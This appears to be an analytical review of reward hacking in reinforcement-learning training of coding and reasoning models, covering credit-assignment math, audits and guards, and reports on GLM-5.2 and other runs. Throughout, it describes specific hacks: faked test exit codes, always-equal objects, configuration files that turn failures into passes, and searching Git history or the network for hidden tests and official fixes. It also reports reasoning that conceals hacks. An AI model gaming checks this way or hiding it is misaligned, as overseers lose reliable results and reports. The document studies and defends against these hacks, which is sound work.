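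The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and failures, then ran GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 answers. Averaged over five seeds, the share of answers that earned the reward rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The model had learned the hack before GRPO began, so the experiment measures how quickly training amplified the hack but doesn't show how a model would discover it.

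Moya and colleagues also derive a condition for hacks to displace correct answers. Let $z$ be the log of the ratio of hacks to correct answers, $p$ the share of answers that earn the reward, and $q$ the share of those that are hacks. Under exact policy-gradient updates in continuous time, $z$ changes at the rate

$$\dot{z} = p(1-p)\left[(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G)\cdot(\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N) + q\,\lVert \bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G \rVert^2\right].$$

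Here $\bar{s}_H$, $\bar{s}_G$ and $\bar{s}_N$ are the average directions that make hacks, correct answers and rejected answers more probable, respectively. The first term can help or hinder hacks, depending on whether changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. The second term always helps hacks, and it grows with their share of the rewarded answers.

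In a simple simulation, correct answers became more common throughout training when hacks started as 10% of rewarded answers. When hacks started at 30%, correct answers became more common and then declined, and at 50% they declined from the start. The exact thresholds depend on the simulation, but the pattern should also matter for hacks that need a setup move, because the derivation treats each response as a whole. In the worked calculation, hacks made up 29% of rewarded episodes at the start, but would make up less than 2% if they required two more moves. Preparation may therefore protect against a hack partly by making it rare enough for correct answers to become more common instead.

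Real coding tools have similar shortcuts. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models on 1,461 hard programming tasks for 500 steps of GRPO. A submission could exploit known weaknesses in the test program by ending it early with an exit code that signalled success, returning an object that compared as equal to anything, or including a configuration file that reported failures as passes. The models learned about these weaknesses from the prompt or from synthetic documents earlier in training.

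All four models learned to hack in both settings. Prompts telling them not to hack delayed and reduced the hacking but didn't prevent it. Writing the configuration file and the code counts as one step under Farquhar and colleagues' definition, because the model wrote both in the same submission, with no response from the computer in between. The file does look a little like a setup move, since it makes wrong code pass.

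The strongest evidence that GRPO's advantages predict hacking comes from experiments with audits. Li, Wang and colleagues (*Audit Where Hacks Pay*, 2026) trained models in two coding environments where about a quarter of the answers already exploited a weak check. A stronger check could expose these exploits but was too resource-intensive to run on every answer, so the researchers asked which answers to audit.

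When $k$ of $K$ answers in a group pass the weak check, rewards take only two values and nobody catches a hack, its advantage is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}}.$$

In a group of 16, a passing response has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only pass, 0.97 if eight pass and 0.25 if fifteen pass. Li and colleagues therefore audited the groups with the fewest passes first. When they caught a hack, they lowered its reward to as far below an ordinary failure's reward as it had originally been above it.

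On LeetCode programming problems, the targeted method brought hacking close to zero within about ten training steps in all three seeds. With the same penalty and budget rule, 36% to 52% of answers were still hacks late in training when auditing groups in random order, and 46% to 56% when auditing individual answers at random. The targeted method needed about half as many audits. Treating a caught hack as an ordinary failure was much less effective, because it only reduced the advantages to zero in groups where every pass was a hack.

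Li and colleagues then added up the advantages that each audit rule assigned to hacks at the start of a run. In 33 of 39 runs, the sign of that total correctly predicted whether the rule would suppress hacking. This supports using advantage calculations to predict training, at least when a hack occupies a whole answer. It doesn't test whether credit reaches the right tokens within an episode.

Large penalties can backfire when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If one caught hack in a group of $K$ answers receives a very large negative reward, its advantage can't fall below $-(K-1)/\sqrt{K}$, while every other answer's advantage approaches $+1/\sqrt{K}$. In a group of eight, each uncaught hack would then get an advantage of about +0.35, the same as an honest failure.

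Hacking also occurs when language models grade open-ended answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained models with GRPO on medical and science questions, grading answers against a list of criteria for each question. It then checked the training grader's decisions against three stronger models. Of the criteria that a weak grader newly credited on medical questions, the share that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, so better grading reduced the problem but didn't end it. Here too, each hack fitted in one answer.

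### Effects on earlier reasoning

A reward that depends only on the final output can still change the text before it. Reasoning before an answer resembles a setup move for a reward hack in that it gets no reward of its own, but training reinforces it when the output that follows is rewarded.

The loan summaries are one example, because the reward for the decision changed their tone even though their only direct reward came from the monitor. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so it favoured mentions of nationality. The agent still left nationality unstated and conveyed it through tone. They suspect that the model already avoided mentioning nationality and learned a hack compatible with that habit.

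*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) measured how little of its reasoning a model needed to earn the reward. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model began to exploit a loophole, its reward and its score on this measure both rose sharply, meaning it could succeed with less reasoning. This happened under both RLOO and GRPO. When a model was trained with GRPO on a version of the task without hacking, the score fell, so success came to depend on fuller reasoning. RLOO and GRPO both give every token in a response the same credit, so these results don't show how a critic would affect the outcome.

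Reasoning may also omit the hack. Hu and colleagues rewarded their models for passing tests and formatting the reasoning correctly, not for concealment. After training with synthetic documents, the two Qwen models produced reasoning that hid or disguised about 30% of their confirmed hacks. For the Llama and Gemma models, the figure was nearly 100%, mostly because the reasoning didn't mention the hack. Uniform credit may help explain this, since successful reasoning gets the same reinforcement whether or not it mentions the hack. The models may also not have needed to reason about a trick they already knew.

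Hu and colleagues cite two studies which found that penalizing disclosure, in reasoning or in final outputs, can teach models to obscure what they are doing. The policy gradient may explain why penalizing final outputs has this effect. If open reasoning about a hack tends to produce an output that admits it, a penalty on the output also makes the open reasoning less likely. An agent that prepared a hack could similarly learn not to state the purpose of its setup.

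### Comparisons between credit methods

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison, but it covers only methods that give every token in a response the same credit. It trained models with GRPO, RLOO and DAPO on an extreme reward that favoured a fixed template. In models with 2 billion parameters, GRPO resisted the hack best. In models with 8 billion, GRPO and DAPO were about equally resistant and RLOO was much worse. RLOO also reached high reward fastest. The paper recommends avoiding RLOO when the reward may be exploitable.

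That advice probably depends on the kind of reward. Suppose one answer in a group of eight uses the template and gets a reward of 10, while the others get 1. RLOO gives the template an advantage of 9, but GRPO gives it only 2.65, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the reward's size. With pass-or-fail rewards, RLOO's advantage falls to 1, while GRPO's stays at 2.65. GRPO's resistance to an extreme reward is therefore poor evidence that it would resist a rare hack on pass-or-fail tests.

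Cheng and colleagues compared RLOO, GRPO, another critic-free method and GAE with a critic, all with the minimum rule and some answer checks. The methods performed similarly for the first 150 steps. GAE learned slightly more slowly, was slightly more stable near the end, and needed about 30% more computation time. The study compared accuracy and stability but did not compare how often each method learned to hack. VinePPO's sampling overhead, which *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) calls substantial, may discourage researchers from including VinePPO in such comparisons.

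None of these experiments trained the same model with GRPO, PPO and Monte Carlo values on a hack that needs a setup move, and a brief literature search found no other experiment that did. MONA and PURE changed the objective, and the audits changed the rewards, so each changed which behaviour scored well. A fair comparison of GRPO, PPO and VinePPO would have to keep the reward and the objective fixed and measure how many episodes each method needs before the setup move becomes common.

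## Reports from production training runs

Z.ai, a Chinese company also called Zhipu AI, switched from group averages to PPO with a critic when it trained GLM-5.2, a coding model released in June 2026. It also reported that GLM-5.2 attempted more reward hacks during training than its predecessor, GLM-5.1. Several other things changed at the same time, so the critic may not be the cause.

### Why Z.ai moved to a critic

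The earlier method gave every token in an episode the same credit. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the first model in the series, describes sampling several attempts at each agent task and subtracting their mean reward from each attempt's reward. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a DeepLearning.AI news article, GLM-5.2's tasks ran so long that Z.ai split individual attempts into pieces, which made them hard to average. A critic can judge each attempt without comparing it to a group of others.

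An agent's record of an episode can split into pieces when its software summarizes old text to save space or starts helper agents with their own histories. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which describes a system for training agents, shows that averaging rewards over these pieces distorts the group average, much as counting each episode's reward once per turn does. Suppose one episode succeeds and splits into three pieces, while another fails and stays whole. The average reward is 1/2 per episode but 3/4 per piece, because the success counts three times. With the per-piece average, each piece of the success has an advantage of 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the failure has −0.75 instead of −0.5.

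Such splits are common. In *Agent Lightning*'s coding runs, only 36% of episodes stayed in one piece, and the average episode produced 2.4 pieces. The system still uses GRPO but avoids the distortion by averaging over whole episodes. According to the same paper, slime, the framework Z.ai uses for its GLM models, averages over pieces. A critic was therefore not the only solution to Z.ai's problem.

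Environment crashes also complicate training on groups of episodes. GLM-5's training discarded any episode in which the agent's environment crashed. If more than half the group survived, it repeated surviving episodes to fill the gaps. Otherwise, it dropped the whole group. SAO, the single-episode method that Z.ai used for GLM-5.2, doesn't use groups, so crashes don't leave it with incomplete ones.

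### The hacks in GLM-5.2's training

The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* relays three examples from Zhipu AI. The model downloaded solution code from GitHub, searched the file system for hidden evaluation files, and chained commands that found secret tests and then fed them into a solution script.

Finding the test files is a setup step, because it earns no reward until the agent reads and uses them. Under Farquhar and colleagues' definition, this is a multi-step hack if the agent searched in one turn and read the files in the next, but not if a single command did everything. Either way, the search and the exploit were probably much closer together than the weak tests at turn 5 and the hollow function at turn 50.

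### Whether the critic caused the increase

Z.ai published neither hack rates nor an experiment that changed only the training method. The table lists the main possible causes and what each one predicts.

| Possible cause | What changed | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Credit method | Group average replaced by a critic | With the same starting model and tasks, PPO produces more hacking than GRPO |
| Capability | Large gains on coding benchmarks | Hacking increases under either method, including within a single run |
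| Episode length | Context of 1 million tokens, up from GLM-5's 200,000 | More hacks per episode, but about as many per turn |
| Tasks | More long and difficult projects | Little difference on tasks that both models attempted |
| Detection | A new system for catching hacks | The gap shrinks if the same detector checks both models' episodes |

The case for the critic is plausible. A critic can learn that success is likely once the contents of a hidden test appear in the transcript, and it may then learn to assign a higher value to the search that usually comes before. With a low λ, it would credit the search even in episodes that later failed. One sign of this would be searches for hidden tests becoming more common in episodes where the agent never used the tests.

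But with λ = 1, a critic leaves the average update the same as REINFORCE's, so on average it wouldn't reinforce the search any more strongly. Z.ai hasn't said which λ it used for GLM-5.2. The settings Hou and colleagues published come from experiments on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The switch could also have increased hacking even if token-level credit played no part. GLM-5's training discarded episodes that began under too old a version of the model. Long episodes are more likely to exceed that limit, so hacks that took a long time would have entered training less often. SAO's episodes are less likely to go out of date, because they don't wait for a group. If GLM-5.1 used GLM-5's rule, GLM-5.2 may have trained on more of its long hacks.

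GLM-5.2 was clearly more capable than GLM-5.1. *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, Z.ai's project page, gives scores of 62.0 for GLM-5.1 and 81.0 for GLM-5.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. (The Decoder gives 63.5 for GLM-5.1.) A similar pattern appeared within a single training run at Alibaba. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) found that as its agent became more capable, it learned to recover reference solutions through various commands in Git, the program that stores a project's history. The developers had already removed later commits and links to the original repositories.

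Longer episodes also give an agent more chances to cheat. An agent with a constant 0.1% chance of looking for hidden tests on each turn would do so in about 5% of 50-turn episodes and 39% of 500-turn episodes.

Task difficulty probably matters too. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models, including GLM-5.3, 20 hard tasks from the large open-source projects Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM. The test environment blocked the network and contained no later commits, but nearly every model still tried to find the official fix. The models usually began with honest work and searched the project's history when they got stuck. They rarely looked for the fix on easier problems.

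Gui concludes that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. That fits the behaviour, but the study covered only finished models, so it can't show which training method produced the shortcut or how quickly the models learned it.

Counts of attempted hacks also depend on the definition. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Xiaomi, measured attempts in a training experiment by counting phrases such as "git log --all", a command that lists a project's full history. Gui treats that command as ordinary engineering, so the two definitions could give very different rates for the same episodes.

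The critic may have contributed to the increase in GLM-5.2's hacking, but independent evidence more strongly supports greater capability and harder tasks as causes. Measuring the critic's share would require repeating the training with only the method changed.

### How blocking a hack affects the search before it

Z.ai responded with a two-stage guard. Rules flag suspicious calls, and a language model then judges the intent of each one. If the model considers a call cheating, the system blocks it, returns dummy data, and lets the episode continue. The Decoder reports that this avoids the instability that aborting episodes would cause.

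Suppose an agent searches for hidden tests in 10% of episodes. After half of those searches, it reads and uses the tests, which gives it a 90% chance of success. In all other cases, it works honestly and succeeds 40% of the time. Without the guard, the value is 0.425 at the start and 0.65 after a search, so the search has a true advantage of 0.225.

Now suppose the guard blocks every attempt to read the tests, and the agent then works honestly, with its usual 40% chance of success. The value is 0.4 with or without the search, so the search's advantage falls to zero, and training neither rewards nor penalizes it.

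Under a uniform advantage, the search still gets credit or blame in each episode. In a group of eight with four successes, GRPO gives both the search and the tokens that requested the hidden tests an advantage of +1.00 if the agent goes on to solve the task honestly, and −1.00 if it fails. These advantages average out over many episodes, as they did for the irrelevant variable name, but in the meantime some updates reinforce an attempted hack that didn't work.

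Once an accurate critic has learned that the guard will block the next step, it gives the search no credit if λ is low. But if the developers turn the guard on partway through training, the critic may be out of date. Suppose it still predicts 0.425 at the start, 0.65 after the search and 0.9 once the agent has written the command to read the tests, then drops to 0.4 when the dummy data arrives. With λ = 0, the search gets +0.225 and the tokens of the blocked command get −0.25 in total.

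Because SAO skips the computer's outputs, it would assign the whole penalty for the drop from 0.9 to 0.4 to the last token of the blocked command. The earlier tokens of that command would share a credit of +0.25. The model would become less likely to complete the command but more likely to search for the tests, until the critic adjusted. With λ = 1, this wouldn't matter on average, because searching and not searching would both get −0.025.

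The guard may also miss some hacks. If it misses one attempt in ten, the search keeps a tenth of its original advantage, or 0.0225, and training would favour whatever ways of reading the tests the guard misses. On the other hand, the dummy data might confuse the agent. If it cut the chance of success after a blocked call to 30%, the search would have an advantage of −0.045, so the method would slightly discourage searching.

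Xiaomi chose a harsher approach for a later model. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a grader that sets the reward of a confirmed hack to zero, then recalculates the group's averages and advantages. If the grader caught every hack in the example above, the search would get an advantage of −0.18. This approach discourages the setup as well as removing its benefit, but the shared advantage also penalizes any good work in the same episode.

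Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of episodes throughout the training of both MiMo-V2.6 models. That is encouraging, although the figure leaves out hacks that the grader missed. The developers had repeatedly used agents to look for exploits in the training environments and fixed what they found, so the low rate can't be attributed to the zero reward alone.

### Similar hacks in other training runs

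Agents trained without a critic can learn the same kinds of cheating. *Agent Lightning* trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on tasks made by inserting bugs into real Python projects. During training, the agent searched the Git history for the correct version and downloaded the original source code with several tools. The developers disabled Git commands, hid the history folder and blocked most network access. This was a research project, and the model was much smaller than GLM-5.2.

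Some of these hacks need preparation. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes agents reconnecting a project to GitHub after the developers had removed the link. Restoring the link earns no reward, but it lets the agent download the official fix in a later step. *One to More, More to One* (2026) audited unrestricted pilot runs and found agents doing the same thing, as well as searching public code sites for the fix. It cites Baker and colleagues' 2025 work at OpenAI, among other studies, as evidence that leaked solutions and test tampering are realistic risks in long coding runs.

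Deleting the answers from the training environment removes the reward for such preparation, as long as the agent can't get them back. Alibaba's experience suggests that preventing this is difficult when the agent has network access. After Alibaba strengthened its blocking rules, the average episode grew from 50 to 130 turns during training. Alibaba interprets this as a sign that the agent had learned to work on longer tasks.

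*SWE-Master* (2026) tested the effect of removing such a guard after training. Throughout training, the system had intercepted attempts to retrieve solutions and returned a warning. When the developers gave the trained agent access to Git, its success rate on coding tasks fell from 61.4% to 58.4%. They identified 28 episodes with attempted hacks, and 57.1% of those succeeded, slightly below the overall rate. They attribute this to the model never having learned to use these exploits well. The attempts may also have come on harder tasks, but the result fits the worked calculation, in which a setup move has little value if the agent rarely manages the exploit.

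### GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from further training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Z.ai again used SAO, with a larger and more varied set of environments, and that the company studied the model's reward hacking and tried to prevent it.

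Part of that effort went into the programs that score the agent. Baseten's *GLM 5.3*, a blog post from a company that hosts the model, describes three checks on each program. The program had to reward a known correct solution, give no reward when the agent did nothing, and give no reward when the agent left the task unfinished. None of these checks involves an agent that cheats, so a program could pass all three and still reward a solution copied from GitHub. Z.ai also addressed this problem more directly by looking for shortcuts in records of agents attempting the tasks, and closing the ones it found.

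None of these accounts of GLM-5.3 gives a rate of hacking during training. That rate would have been a useful comparison, because Z.ai kept the base model and the main training method while expanding the tasks. The earlier switch to a critic therefore couldn't have explained a second increase in hacking.
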